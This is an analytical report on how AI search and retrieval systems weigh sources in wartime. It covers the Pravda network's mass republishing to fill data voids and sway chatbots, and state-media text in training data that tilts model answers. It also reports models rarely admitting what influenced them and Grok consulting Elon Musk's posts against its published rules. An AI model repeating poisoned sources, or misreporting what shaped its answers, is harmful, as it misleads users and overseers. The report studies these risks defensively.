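These types of evidence can still depend on one another. A second newspaper's analysis of the same satellite image guards against a misreading but not against a wrong date or location. Hospital records don't independently confirm a health ministry's total if the ministry compiled it from those records. Interviews with ten witnesses may add little to a ministry press officer's account if the officer chose the witnesses. Munition remains need a record of who found them and where, since anyone can move a fragment.

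Tracing reports to their original sources matters even more because language models tend to favour repeated text. *How retriever redundancy and diversity impact RAG effectiveness* (2026) cites research in which repetition from a single source swayed models as strongly as support from several sources.

### Data voids

Sometimes a search finds little except copies. In *Data Voids*, Golebiewski and boyd (2018) call a search term a "data void" when its relevant results are "limited, non-existent, or deeply problematic". According to GCDI's summary of their work, also titled *Data Voids*, most voids do no harm until an event makes many people search for the same term. War constantly produces such terms, because few people outside the area search for a particular village or missile until an attack makes it news.

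A propagandist can also create a void by inventing a name. After Russia attacked the Ukrainian city of Kryvyi Rih on 17 January 2025, Russian state media reported that the strike had killed a Danish F-16 instructor named Jepp Hansen. *AI and Data Voids* (Sadeghi, 2025) explains that the name had previously led only to an obscure 19th-century immigrant to the United States. Denmark's military denied having such an instructor, but such denials take time to appear online. Until then, a search that includes the name mostly finds pages repeating the story. Sadeghi works for NewsGuard, which sells AI companies protection against such claims, but the mechanism doesn't depend on NewsGuard's data.

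Gaps in reliable coverage are often larger in smaller languages. A claim that Ukrainian, Russian and English reporters have thoroughly debunked may have no reliable coverage in Finnish or Gaelic. A system that searches only in the user's language can miss the debunking.

### How the Pravda network fills the gaps

The Pravda network is a group of pro-Russian websites that republish large volumes of material. *Portal Kombat* (2024), by the French government agency VIGINUM, gave the first detailed account of it. France supports Ukraine, so VIGINUM's conclusions need the same scrutiny as any other official claim. But VIGINUM published the server addresses and shared code that connect the sites, which outsiders can check.

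According to VIGINUM, the sites produce nothing original. Software copies text from pro-Russian social media accounts, Russian news agencies and the websites of local institutions, then translates it, sometimes badly. One French article called the foreign minister, Catherine Colonna, "The Column". The operators choose sources to suit each target country.

In under three months of 2023, five of the sites published 152,464 articles, or about 340 per site per day. They had few human readers, with an average of about 31,000 visits per site in November. But publishing so many articles helps them match unusual searches. The French site didn't appear among the first results for general terms such as "France Ukraine", but it came first on Google for some rare, specific queries about current events. A model that turns a user's question into several narrow searches may well produce such queries.

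By 2026 the Pravda network was publishing in more than 80 languages on more than 150 websites, according to DFRLab's *Sanctioned Kremlin-affiliated content persists via Pravda Network* (2026). Its five largest sources were TASS, RIA Novosti, Lenta, Komsomolskaya Pravda and RT. The network's copying is well documented, but researchers disagree about why chatbots sometimes repeat its claims.

The French site named its source at the bottom of each article, so a system could trace the text back one step, unless a filter had removed that line. Tracing it further is often harder. Maldita.es' *A third of their content ends up on Pravda* (2025) examined the 25 Telegram channels that the network's sites for Spain cite most. Those channels draw on about 1,200 others, with Sputnik and TASS prominent among them, and only 12 of the 25 say who runs them.

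Other websites also make the copies look more respectable by linking to them. ISD's *Link by link hundreds of webpages cite pro-Russia Pravda network* found links to the network on the sites of established magazines, including *Jacobin* and *The National Interest*. In December 2023 someone added two of the network's articles as sources to a French Wikipedia page about the Red Sea. Blocking the network's domains only partly solves the problem, because the operators keep adding new ones.

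Occasionally the original source is a non-Russian outlet. On 3 February 2026, nine Telegram channels and twenty Pravda sites reported that Ukraine's president had told Belgium's prime minister in a call that the front was "catastrophic". All of them referred to a short article by Radio Prima, a local Belgian station that mostly covers entertainment. DFRLab found no official statement or other report of the call and concluded that it probably never happened. No list of Russian media would include Radio Prima, so a system that traced all 29 copies to it would still have needed to assess how an entertainment station could know about a private call between two leaders.

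## Building source weights into a retrieval system

Labels, likelihood ratios and records of who copied whom improve an answer only if the system uses them to write it. A language model gives some sources more weight than others even before a developer adds anything, so any design has to start from that weighting.

### What models do untaught

Schuster and colleagues tested how the type of source affects which of two conflicting claims a language model accepts. They used invented facts so that models could not answer from memory. They took 373 fictional people, buildings, organisations and other entities and changed one detail at a time, such as a date of birth or the location of a headquarters, to produce 7,440 pairs of equally plausible but contradictory records. They attributed each record to an invented government agency, newspaper, private individual or social media user, then had thirteen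 open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, choose between the two versions.

The researchers' metric is the change in a model's choice when the prompt names the sources:

$$\text{preference} = P(A \mid \text{sources named}) - P(A \mid \text{no sources named})$$

Suppose a model gives answer A a probability of 50% when it sees no sources, and 65% when a registry supports A and a private individual supports B. Its preference for the registry is then 15 percentage points. The reported preference is the average over all the pairs, with each pair shown in both orders because models also favour answers based on the order they appear in.

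Governments came first, newspapers second, and private individuals and social media users last. Eleven of the 13 models ranked both kinds of institution above both kinds of individual. The order was consistent, but the preferences were not always strong. Gemma-3-4B, one of the smallest models, favoured governments over social media users by only 3.4 points.

Repeating the less trusted source's text reversed the models' preference for the government. When two social media users gave the same record in two separate tables, all 13 models switched to the users' version, and the preference shifted by 33.9 points on average. Showing one user's record twice shifted it by 30.0 points. When the record appeared once under both users' names, the preference shifted by only 6.2 points and the models stayed with the government. Most of the effect therefore came from repeating the text rather than from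 adding a second source.

If a retrieval system counts copies as separate evidence during a war, ten copies of a ministry's briefing could outweigh one careful investigation. A widely copied rumour could likewise outweigh a correct official statement, so the effect could help anyone.

The experiment is weaker evidence of how much weight models give to governments at war, because it tested peacetime facts such as birth dates and headquarters, for which a government registry often does hold the best record. Favouring the registry is reasonable for such facts, but it doesn't show that the same models would accept a defence ministry's account of its own airstrike. The models also had to answer without reasoning first, and all of them are now several generations old.

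The names of real news outlets also affect which articles models choose. *In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?* (Khan, Amani and colleagues, 2026) gave 12 models three articles on each of 3,855 news events, one each from a left-leaning, a centrist and a right-leaning outlet, and asked them to pick one. The larger models mostly favoured left-leaning and centrist outlets. When the researchers swapped the outlets' names, these models picked right-leaning stories labelled with the name of a left-leaning or centrist outlet.

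In *Media Source Matters More Than Content*, Dai, Cao and colleagues (2025) gave models one left-leaning and one right-leaning article on the same event. GPT-4o gave about 55% of its citations to the left-leaning articles, and swapping the outlets' names nearly reversed the split. The model correctly identified an article's political leaning 64% of the time from the text alone and 99.8% of the time from the outlet's name alone.

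Newer models show the same pattern, though the test covered shopping, hotels and research papers rather than news. *Source Preference in the Wild* (Song, Park and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 models, including GPT-5.6-Luna and Gemini 3.7 Flash, that ran their own searches. It compared pairs of items in which one met one fewer of the user's requirements than the other. When the worse item came from a site the model favoured and the better one from a site it avoided, the model chose the worse item a median of 68% of the time. With the sites reversed, it chose the worse item 2% of the time.

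*Information Discernment in Large Language Models* (Ashkinaze, Kurek and colleagues, 2026) seems at first to contradict all this. The researchers asked 13 models, the newest of them GPT-5, questions with numerical answers, then told them the number that one of 132 news sites had given. How far the models revised their answers had a correlation of 0.03 with the site's reliability and 0.07 with its popularity, where 0 means no relationship. Larger and newer models were no better at taking reliability into account.

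These findings are compatible because a source's name can decide which of two versions a model picks even if the names it prefers have little to do with reliability. So a developer can't count on the model's built-in weighting, and waiting for a larger model may not help.

### Site lists and rankings

The bluntest control is a list of sites that the search is allowed or forbidden to return. It costs little to run and works well when one kind of source can settle the question. *CIVI* (2026), a benchmark of questions about American public services, accepts only government sites as authoritative on benefits, eligibility and procedures. For a question about San Francisco, it accepts city, California and federal government sites. Those governments make the rules that the user is asking about, but a government's statement about who bombed a town does not settle who did it.

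In a war, a block list, like any ban on state media, removes official statements that users may need and misses copies on other sites. A list of allowed sites can't supply pages that publishers withhold. FDD (2026), a Washington think tank, cites a study by the public relations firm BuzzStream in which 71% of major news sites blocked AI systems from retrieving their pages. *Curated retrieval versus open web search in public AI information services* (2026) calls the choice between a controlled collection and the open web a trade-off between coverage and trust.

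A gentler control is to include a reliability score when ranking results. This keeps every page available and adds almost no computation to a search. But someone has to set the score, and fixed scores usually favour officials. *Verified Misguidance* (2026), which measures citation failures, scores kinds of sources by subject and gives government bodies 4 or 5 out of 5 on subjects from education to travel. Those scores are sensible for school curricula and food safety, but a developer who extended them to war would put a defence ministry at the top of results about its own airstrikes.

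In 2024 Hwang and colleagues proposed estimating each source's reliability by checking it against the other sources. This avoids a fixed preference for official sources, but like other truth-discovery methods, it can rate sources as reliable when they have copied the same error. Ranking mistakes are also hard to notice, because a user who reads the answer cannot tell that an investigation fell from third place to thirtieth.

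### Labels and instructions

A system can also attach a label to each page and let the model decide how much weight to give it. The labels could draw on *MEDIAREF* (2026), a public collection of background checks, which summarise an outlet's ownership, editorial practices, political orientation and factual record. Labels lengthen every prompt, and people have to keep them up to date.

The evidence that models use information about source reliability well is weak. *ConflictScore* (2026) reports a small trial in which a model assessed how trustworthy each retrieved document was before rewriting its answers. The model's score on a test of common misconceptions rose from 85.03 to 85.19. When Ashkinaze and colleagues had models rate a site before revising their answers, the correlation between the site's reliability and the models' revisions rose from about 0.03 to 0.09. The models' ratings correlated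 at 0.41 with those of experts, and their revisions correlated at only 0.46 with their own ratings. Supplying accurate ratings would fix the errors in the models' ratings, but the models would probably still not follow those ratings closely when revising.

Models can also misidentify sources. Khan and colleagues found that GPT-4.1 Nano favoured the Associated Press's fact-checking service in 80% of comparisons when given the service's name, but in 53% when given its handle on X. They warn that impostors could exploit such gaps. A system should therefore use the web domain and other records to establish who runs a site, rather than let the model infer this from the name on the page. Hiding all source names would remove the problem, but Dai and colleagues advise against it because the model would lose a signal that separates reputable journalism from unverified pages.

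Instructions are the easiest method to add, but their results vary the most. Telling models not to favour any outlet had little effect in tests by Khan and colleagues. In tests by Dai and colleagues, asking for unbiased citations increased the bias in nearly all cases. Schuster and colleagues told models to assess each source's credibility and ignore simple repetition, which weakened the effect of repeated text but usually not enough to restore the original ranking of sources.

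Specific instructions sometimes work better. *Brand-as-Memory* (2026) tested a model that reads both images and text, instructing it to weigh only the evidence in an article and ignore the publisher. The effect of the outlet's name fell by 89%. That instruction goes too far for war reporting, because a system needs to account for whether the publisher is a party to the conflict.

Instructions to be sceptical can also make a model distrust good evidence. In *Trust, but Don't Verify*, Pradhan and Goley (2026) gave six models a workplace discussion in which four sources disagreed and one supported its estimate with statistics. Impossible statistics increased that source's influence about 74% as much as valid ones did, even though the models could often spot the flaw when they saw the claim alone.

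Pradhan and Goley then told the models to check whether each source's numbers were consistent. They measured reliance on a scale from 0, where the model follows the other sources, to 1, where it follows the one with the statistics. GPT-5.4's reliance fell from 0.48 to 0.29 when the statistics were impossible, but also from 0.58 to 0.43 when they were valid. Pradhan and Goley call the overall result blanket scepticism. Claude Opus 4.5 distinguished the two somewhat better, with its reliance falling from 0.67 to 0.43 on impossible statistics and only from 0.68 to 0.63 on valid ones.

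An instruction to "be sceptical of governments" could fail in the same way, by making a model discount an accurate evacuation warning as much as a false denial.

### Training

Pan and colleagues introduced credibility-aware training in 2024. Each document in the prompt carries a credibility label, and training examples teach the model to rely on the better-rated documents. This gives the model practice using the labels, which it doesn't get when they are only added to a prompt. But training costs far more than prompting, developers have to repeat it for each new model, and the quality of the answers is still limited by the quality of the labels.

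Schuster and colleagues used training to remove repetition bias. They kept one copy of Gemma-3-4B unchanged, as a teacher T, and trained a second copy, the student S, to minimise this quantity:

$$0.2\,D_{KL}\big(T(U)\,\|\,S(U)\big) + 0.8\,D_{KL}\big(T(U)\,\|\,S(R)\big)$$

U is a prompt in which each record appears once, R is the same prompt with one record repeated, and D measures how much two sets of probabilities differ. The first term keeps the student close to the original model. The second penalises the student for changing its answer when a record appears twice.

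Combined with an instruction to consider credibility, this training worked well. In conflicts between a government and an unnamed source, the shift caused by repetition fell from 45.9 points to 9.55, a reduction of 79.2%. The model kept 72.5% of its original preference for the government. The training examples included only newspapers and private individuals, so the effect carried over to kinds of source the model had not been trained on. But the method preserves the original model's ranking of sources. If that model gave too much weight to ministries, the trained model would too, and more consistently.

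A more recent method rewards a model for handling sources well. Zhao and colleagues trained a small model to score answers by checking whether each one cites several sources, whether those sources are independent, whether the answer acknowledges conflicts between them and names who disagrees, and whether it weighs them sensibly. They then used the scores to train another model, Qwen3-8B, to write answers from a fixed set of documents. Its average score from a separate judge rose from 2.83 to 4.19 out of 7.

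The scores measure how an answer uses evidence, not whether the answer is true. The last check also measures whether the answer weighs the sources' authority, so in a war a developer would have to define authority as more than official rank.

Training can also create an unintended bias. Song and colleagues trained three small models to choose the better of two products, each labeled with the name of an invented shop. In one version, the better product came from the same shop in 80% of the examples. After this training, the models chose that shop 70% to 75% of the time when the two products were equally good. When the training examples were balanced, they chose it about half the time.

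If a developer trains a model mostly on questions about visas, taxes and building rules, the official page will usually be right, and the model may learn to trust official pages on everything. A balanced training set would also include official claims about war, both some that proved true and some that proved false, because adding only exposed lies would teach the model to distrust official sources too much.

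### When to leave a question open

The last option is to let the model answer that the evidence doesn't settle the question. Schuster and colleagues tried this by adding the answer "Can't be answered", which was arguably correct, since nothing in the prompt could resolve the conflict. Nine of the 13 models assigned this answer an average probability below 13%, even with the sources named. The other four assigned it between 40% and 56%.

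Yuanbao, a deployed system, also failed to acknowledge conflicts between retrieved documents in 32 of the 256 answers in the audit by Zhao and colleagues. A developer who tests only for correctness would miss this problem, since all of these answers had passed a correctness test.

A system that leaves a question open whenever a party to the conflict is involved would tell users almost nothing in the first days of a war, and it could withhold a warning they need. It makes more sense to leave a question open only when the independent evidence is thin or evenly divided, and to make that decision outside the model.

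### A workable design

No single control is enough, but several of them can work together in six steps:

1. Decide whether the user is asking what a government said, what it has ordered or intends, or what happened.
2. Split each page into separate claims, and keep qualifying words such as "appears".
3. Store with each claim who made it, whether that speaker is a party to this conflict, the date, the original source and any evidence offered.
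4. Group the claims that share an original source.
5. Weight each group according to the type of question.
6. Give the model each group once, with its details and weight, and keep a log of the weights.

The stored details can include an Admiralty rating. They also supply information that a model might otherwise guess. When a product's price was missing, Song and colleagues saw models infer that a favoured shop was cheap. Adding the same price to both products reduced the favouritism in all five models they tested.

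The system should give the model each group only once, because merging two identical tables into one removed most of the effect in the repetition experiment. The system still has to state how many independent sources support a claim, or it will undercount genuine confirmation.

The retrieval system has to weight sources differently for each type of question, because models may not adjust well enough on their own. Khan and colleagues found that models favoured a medical journal in 96% of comparisons for health papers and 19% for computer vision papers. But the models' preferences among news outlets changed much less with the subject.

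The log has to be kept outside the model because models are poor at identifying what influenced them. In tests reported in *Did the Model Use That?* (2026), when a suggestion had influenced the answer, Claude Opus 5.5 acknowledged it in only 10% of cases, GPT-6.1-sol in 17%, and GPT-5.5 in 55%. But GPT-5.5 also credited the suggestion in 23% of the cases where it had made no difference.

The main drawback is the extra processing, since a model has to read and split every page before the answering model receives any of it. That first model can also attribute a statement to the wrong speaker or drop a qualification, and every later step will repeat the mistake. People should check a sample of its work, especially claims about responsibility and deaths. The experiments support separate parts of this design, but none tested the whole design on war reporting.

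### One claim, step by step

In an invented case, two countries, North and South, are at war, and on 4 May an explosion destroys the market in Sarun, a southern town. A user asks whether the North bombed it. The search returns nine pages, which the system reduces to three claims.

| Claim | Speaker | Party to the conflict | Date | Original source | Pages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A northern aircraft bombed the market | South's defence ministry | Yes | 4 May | Ministry briefing | 5 |
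| The North flew no missions near Sarun | North's military | Yes | 5 May | Military statement | 3 |
| Fragments at the market come from a bomb that only the North uses | Open-source investigators | No | 7 May | A resident's photographs | 1 |

The question is about what happened, so the system weighs both governments' statements as claims by interested parties. Suppose the odds that the North was responsible start even. The South would blame the North in 95% of cases where the North was responsible and in 60% of cases where the North wasn't, for example if one of the South's own air-defence missiles had fallen on the town. The accusation's likelihood ratio is 0.95/0.60, or 1.58. The North's military usually denies its strikes, so its denial has a ratio of 0.84.

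Counting each of the two statements once raises the probability that the North did it to 57%. If the system had treated all eight official pages as independent, it would have reached 86%, only because more sites copied the South's statement than the North's.

The photographs change the result much more. If such photographs would appear in 60% of cases where the North was responsible and 6% of cases where it wasn't, the likelihood ratio is 10 and the probability that the North was responsible rises to 93%.

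Suppose the system then finds that the southern ministry supplied the photographs, and the resident only reposted them. The ministry had a motive to plant or mislabel fragments, so the system raises the 6% to 30%, even though the investigators' page hasn't changed. The ratio falls to 2 and the probability to 73%. Because the system logged each weight separately, it can correct this one without starting again.

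On 9 May the North's military admits that one of its pilots hit the market by mistake. The system first confirms that the admission appeared on an official channel. It then replaces the denial's ratio of 0.84 with 50, on the assumption that the North almost never makes false admissions. The probability rises to more than 99%, even with the doubtful photographs counted at their lower weight.

If the user had asked what the North said about Sarun, the system could answer without this arithmetic. It would retrieve both northern statements and report that the military denied the strike on 5 May and admitted it four days later.

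## The risk of making models defer to governments

A developer could skip most of that design and tell the model to accept whatever the responsible government says. The rule would be easy to implement and explain, and it would usually give correct answers about visas and tax deadlines. It would fail in a case like the invented bombing of Sarun, because the two governments contradicted each other.

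### Arguments against deference

A deferential model does more damage than a deferential newspaper because so many people share its mistakes. Suppose 1,000 editors separately decide whether to believe a false official claim, and each has a 20% chance of believing it. About 200 will believe it, and nearly always between 175 and 225, so readers will see other editors dispute it. If all 1,000 rely on one model with the same 20% chance of error, the average over many claims is still 200, but on any one claim they are all right or all wrong. When the model is wrong, none of them disputes the claim, so readers get no warning.

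*Claude's Constitution* (2026), which sets out how Anthropic wants its Claude models to behave, similarly says that because Claude talks with so many people at once, nudging them towards its own views could affect society far more than one person doing the same. The same could be true if Claude nudged people towards a ministry's views.

But the comparison overstates how independent editors are. Journalists at leading outlets tend to follow the range of official opinion, so 1,000 editors would not make 1,000 independent judgments. A company can also correct a model for every user in an afternoon, which nobody can do for 200 newspapers. And a model that automatically distrusted officials would spread its mistakes just as widely as one that deferred to them, so the argument counts against any crude rule that millions of people share.

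A government also influences the record that an AI system would use to judge its reliability. Suppose two governments each make 100 claims about a war, and 30 of each government's claims are false. If outsiders expose 15 of the first government's false claims and 3 of the second's, the first will appear 85% accurate and the second 97% accurate. A system that deferred to the government with the better record would be rewarding it for secrecy.

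Officials can also influence what independent sources report. *Exposing the obscured influence of state-controlled media* estimates that when another Russian outlet used a quotation after state-controlled media had, it did so because of their earlier use in 24.2% of cases on average. The figure was 24.7% for Echo of Moscow, a radio station known for its independence. An AI system can reduce this problem by scoring governments only on claims that outside evidence has settled, but then it has few claims to score.

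Deference is most dangerous when a government has silenced the people who could contradict it. In early 2020, Chinese authorities reported no clear evidence that the new coronavirus spread between people. *DeepSeek for healthcare* describes how the authorities restricted doctors from sharing contrary evidence while international health organisations amplified the claim. The World Health Organization repeated the claim on 14 January, and six days later a Chinese government expert confirmed that the virus was spreading between people. A system that deferred to health authorities would have had two sources in agreement, although the WHO was repeating what China had reported.

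When nobody contradicts a ministry's claim, the strength of that evidence depends on whether witnesses could have spoken. Suppose that in a country with a free press, a ministry's claims go uncontradicted 95% of the time when they are true and 20% of the time when they are false. If a claim seemed 50% likely to be true and nobody contradicts it, its probability rises to 83%. If witnesses risk prison for speaking, the figures might be 99% and 90%, and the same silence raises the probability to only 52%. When reporters can visit a site freely and none of them disputes the ministry's account, their silence counts in its favour.

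A model that defers to governments also has to choose between governments that are fighting each other, and its choice will probably depend on where its developer is based. According to *Large language models reflect the ideology of their creators*, a model's region of origin affects its answers through the training data, the languages it supports, and content rules based on local norms or law. An American model could easily end up deferring to CENTCOM about Lamerd, and a Russian model to the Russian defence ministry about Bucha, even if both developers acted in good faith.

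A developer might reply that some governments deserve more deference because courts, opposition parties and reporters can catch them lying. The risk of exposure does discourage false statements, but it depends on who could check the particular claim, so models should assess claims individually rather than defer to whole countries. A model that deferred to the United States in August 1964 would have accepted its false report of a second attack in the Gulf of Tonkin.

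### Arguments for official sources

Governments sometimes know things that nobody else can. On 8 January 2020 a Ukrainian airliner crashed near Tehran, killing all 176 people on board, and Iranian officials denied that a missile had hit it. The next day Canada's prime minister, Justin Trudeau, said that intelligence from several sources pointed to an Iranian missile, but he didn't publish the intelligence. On 11 January Iran's armed forces admitted shooting the plane down by mistake.

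An AI system that dismissed official claims would have rejected Trudeau's correct statement that an Iranian missile had shot down Flight 752. But if it had deferred to the government with the best access to information, it would have believed Iran's denials for three days, because nobody was better placed than Iran's own air-defence units to know what they had fired. A government's access to information is a reason to take its claims seriously before public proof appears, but not a sufficient reason to believe them.

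Officials in some countries also answer for what they say. On 4 September 2009, a German colonel in Afghanistan ordered an airstrike on two stolen fuel tankers near Kunduz, which killed dozens of civilians. Germany's defence minister, Franz Josef Jung, at first insisted that only Taliban fighters had died. In late November, the newspaper *Bild* reported that his ministry had received early evidence of civilian deaths. Jung, by then labour minister, left the cabinet, and the country's top soldier lost his post. The owner of an anonymous account would have lost nothing by making the same claim. So a named minister's claim deserves some extra weight, but in this case the penalty came only after twelve weeks and a newspaper investigation, and it didn't prevent the false statement.

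Treating a ministry like an anonymous account would discard useful information, because the ministry has a known identity and a record, while an account that appeared last week could belong to a witness, a prankster or an intelligence service. Models also tend to rank governments above individuals only until somebody repeats the individual's claim, so a developer who removed that ranking might let whoever posts most determine the answer. But a model should rely on the ranking only when neither side offers evidence. The video from the dead medic's phone in Rafah, whoever posted it, deserved more weight than the Israeli army's first account.

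Propagandists also gain when people distrust every official equally. After a missile destroyed Malaysia Airlines flight 17 over eastern Ukraine in July 2014, Russian officials and state-controlled media offered several incompatible explanations, including a Ukrainian fighter jet and a Ukrainian missile. Together, these explanations could persuade people that no government's account could be trusted. People who concluded that would also have ignored the Dutch-led criminal investigation, which published intercepted calls and traced the missile to a Russian brigade. A Dutch court convicted three men in 2022.

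That is a strong argument against reflexive distrust, but it doesn't support deference, since Russia's explanations were official too. The investigators deserved more trust because they published evidence that outsiders could examine and that a court then tested.

Something close to deference does make sense for warnings. If an army tells people to leave a district, a model should relay the order prominently even if the model estimates the chance of an attack at one in ten, because leaving needlessly usually does much less harm than staying when the attack comes. It should add any reports that the road out is under fire. The model can pass on the warning without endorsing the army's reasons for issuing it.

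### How deference gets into a model

Few developers would deliberately write a rule that makes a model defer to governments. The best-documented way a model can learn to do so by accident is through its training text. In *State media control influences large language models*, Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026) searched the Chinese part of CulturaX, a public collection of web text, for long passages that overlapped with government-directed news. They compared it with about 531,000 newspaper articles that followed government scripts and 199,000 articles from an app that teaches Communist Party thought.

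In total, 3.1 million documents matched, or 1.64% of the dataset, which is about 41 times the number from Chinese-language Wikipedia. Among documents that mentioned particular political leaders or institutions, the share that matched ranged from about 3% to 24%. Only 12% of the matched documents came from a known government or news site, so a filter based on web addresses would miss most of them.

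To test whether such text changes a model's answers, the researchers further trained Llama 2 13B, a small open model, on one of three kinds of Chinese text: scripted news, other state-controlled news on similar topics and dates, or ordinary web pages. After training on 6,400 scripted articles, almost 80% of the model's answers about China were more favourable to the government than the original model's. The other two kinds of text also made its answers more favourable, but less strongly.

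Commercial models show a pattern that fits this. Nine research assistants compared GPT-3.5's answers to the same questions in Chinese and English, without knowing which was which. They judged the Chinese answer more favourable to China's government 75% of the time, compared with about 50% for questions on other subjects. Across 37 countries, the less free the press was, the more the local-language answers favoured the government compared with the English ones. Good Authority's *State media control impacts the output of U.S.-based LLMs* reports the same pattern in GPT-5.5 and says the researchers have no evidence that governments were trying to influence the models.

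These studies measured how favourable a model's answers were to a government, not whether the model accepted official accounts of an attack. The extra-training experiment probably exaggerates the effect, since recent training text has more influence on a model's answers. It seems plausible that a model that describes a government more favourably would also accept its denials more readily, but that still needs to be tested.

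Developers who filter out one government's propaganda can end up relying on another government's judgement. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026) argues for filtering Russian-language training text more heavily because Russian law suppresses opposing views, which makes the remaining text one-sided. It cites restrictions that Latvia's media regulator placed on sites linked to Russian state-controlled media as support. This reasoning holds for any country that punishes dissent. But Latvia supports Ukraine, and its regulator's list of Russian sites can't help developers find one-sided text from other governments.

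The people who rate answers during training can also introduce deference. A rater with a few minutes can't establish who bombed a market, but can see that one answer cites a ministry and the other a little-known investigator. Google's public guidelines for people who rate search results describe the government's passport page as the unique, official source on renewing a passport. That is correct, but a rater could easily come to trust a defence ministry's claims about a war in the same way. Companies rarely publish the full instructions they give to raters of chatbot answers, so outsiders can't tell how often this happens.

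A list of approved sites can make an AI system defer to a government without any change to the model. In October 2021 China's internet regulator published a list of 1,358 outlets whose news other websites may republish. The regulator dropped Caixin, a business magazine known for its investigations, from the list. A search assistant that retrieved only from those outlets would defer to the Chinese government on many subjects even if its model were impartial.

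### What three governments require

*Political censorship in large language models originating from China* distinguishes between biases a model inherits from society and restrictions a state orders companies to impose. China, Russia and the United States have all issued rules that could affect answers about a war, but each country's rules bind different people.

| Rule | Whom it binds | What it requires | What it doesn't reach |
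|---|---|---|---|
| China's interim measures on generative AI (2023) | Companies that offer generative AI to the public in mainland China | Uphold "core socialist values", and generate nothing that incites subversion, harms the national image or undermines unity | Research, internal company use and services offered only abroad |
| Article 207.3 of Russia's criminal code (2022) | Anyone who publicly spreads information about Russia's forces | Spread no "knowingly false" information about what those forces do | Claims about other countries' armies |
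| US Executive Order 14319 (2025) | Federal agencies and, through contracts, companies that sell them language models | "Truth-seeking" and "ideological neutrality" | Models that companies offer to the public |

China's measures require a provider that finds illegal content to stop generating it, correct the model and report to the authorities, though they don't explicitly require the model to believe official statements. Under a technical standard from 2024, a model should also refuse at least 95% of a set of forbidden test questions, but no more than 5% of a second set, which includes questions about China's political system and history. The provider therefore can't rely on refusals alone and needs the model to give acceptable answers on those subjects.

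In *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) sent ten models political requests that were identical except for the country. The Chinese models refused requests about China much more often than the same requests about a foreign or fictional place. They also refused more often when a request would help people organise, even peacefully and in support of the government. In Chinese, they tended to deflect rather than refuse outright.

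The gap between countries also appeared in openly downloadable models, so Chinese legal restrictions may affect even users whom Chinese law doesn't cover. Liu and colleagues can't show that regulation caused the pattern, because Chinese models also differ in their training data and design. They tested the models with requests about political activity rather than war. If the pattern carries over to war, a Chinese model would probably be more evasive about a clash in the Taiwan Strait than about an airstrike in Sudan.

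Russia's article doesn't mention AI, but it could still affect AI companies. Russian criminal law applies to individuals, so prosecutors would have to charge an employee rather than the firm, but regulators can block a service without prosecuting anyone. On the first day of the 2022 invasion, the media regulator, Roskomnadzor, told news outlets to use only official Russian sources when covering it. A Russian company building a search assistant would have good reason to follow that order too.

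Under the American order, by contrast, models that agencies buy should acknowledge uncertainty "where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory", which is good advice for any question about a war. Developers must not deliberately build in ideological judgements unless the user asks for them or can readily see them. The order does not require models to agree with the Pentagon, and agencies can make exceptions for national security systems.

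The risk comes from how officials might enforce the order. It gives diversity, equity and inclusion as its example of ideological dogma, and the government, as the customer, decides whether a seller has complied. If an agency ends a contract over a violation, the seller may have to pay for removing the model. A company unsure how officials would react to a model's answer about an American airstrike has some reason to soften that answer. Companies often sell much the same model to the government and the public, so a change made for the government could also reach the public.

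### What developers have published

In its Model Spec, a public document on how its models should behave, OpenAI (2025) tells them to answer factual questions with evidence from "reliable sources". The passage doesn't define "reliable", so it's unclear whether a defence ministry qualifies. When views differ, the model should give each one attention in proportion to its "level of acceptance and evidential support". But in a war, a government that controls the press can win wide acceptance at home for a claim with almost no evidence, and the passage doesn't specify whose acceptance counts.

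The same document forbids models to avoid a topic just because it is sensitive, on the ground that refusing "implicitly endorses the status quo narrative". In wartime that narrative is often the government's. Businesses that build on OpenAI's models can change the default viewpoint, so a news app could adopt its own government's view. But in ChatGPT itself, outside customisation must not introduce biases or omissions that stop users from forming informed opinions.

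OpenAI has since revised the document. According to its *Model Release Notes* (2026), an August 2026 update clarified how models should handle false or unsupported premises. The update is directly relevant to questions such as "Why did the US bomb Lamerd?", which assume a disputed claim is true.

Under Anthropic's constitution, Claude should match its confidence to the evidence even when that puts it "in tension with the positions of official scientific or government bodies". This allows Claude to disagree with official sources when the evidence supports it, without encouraging disagreement for its own sake. The constitution also treats deliberately vague answers given to avoid controversy as a breach of honesty.

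But the rule that matters most in wartime, how much weight to give each source, may not be public. Anthropic gives advice on weighting search results as an example of the more specific guidelines it might write, and says it may use some guidelines mainly in training "without broad publication". Any such guideline must be consistent with the constitution, but many different weightings could be. Mor, Abend and colleagues note in *Professor Yuval Shany discusses Claude's new constitution in latest article* that the constitution covers only Claude's mainline, general-purpose models, so it doesn't settle what a specialised military version would do.

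Musk's company xAI began publishing Grok's instructions in May 2025, after an unauthorised change made the model bring up "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations. One instruction was to be "extremely skeptical" and not to "blindly defer to mainstream authority or media". In a July 2025 version, xAI told Grok to look for sources representing all parties and to assume that subjective viewpoints from the media are biased.

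That second instruction covers journalists but not governments, so it could lead Grok to give official statements more weight relative to independent reporting. Telling Grok to be "extremely skeptical" may also make it discount good evidence, as similar instructions did with other models.

A model's published rules don't guarantee how it will behave. In July 2025, users found that when they asked Grok which side it supported in the Israeli–Palestinian conflict, it searched for Elon Musk's posts before answering, although its published instructions hadn't told it to. Anthropic similarly warns that Claude's answers might not always match its constitution.

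### Militaries as customers

The Pentagon is a customer of AI companies as well as a source on the wars it fights. *Grok helped strike 2,000 targets at Iran* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that in a 2026 court statement, the Pentagon's AI chief credited Grok with helping American forces attack 2,000 targets in Iran and called the model's continued operation a matter of paramount national security. If someone asks Grok whether an American strike killed civilians, one of the main sources is therefore an institution that uses Grok and has defended its maker in court. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic also won Pentagon contracts in 2025, each worth up to $200 million.

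A contract alone doesn't show that a model's answers are biased. The staff who manage the contract may have no influence over training, and a company that slanted its answers would risk its reputation with every other customer. It would be evidence of bias if Grok accepted the Pentagon's claims more readily than equally well-supported claims from other militaries, and models without such contracts didn't. The case would be stronger if this difference appeared or grew soon after the contract began.

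Governments do put pressure on AI companies, though. In early 2026 the Pentagon labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company refused to drop its limits on using Claude for mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. Anthropic challenged the decision in court. The dispute was about how the military could use the model, not what the model told the public about wars, but it showed other suppliers that disagreeing with the Pentagon can lead to penalties.

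### Safeguards

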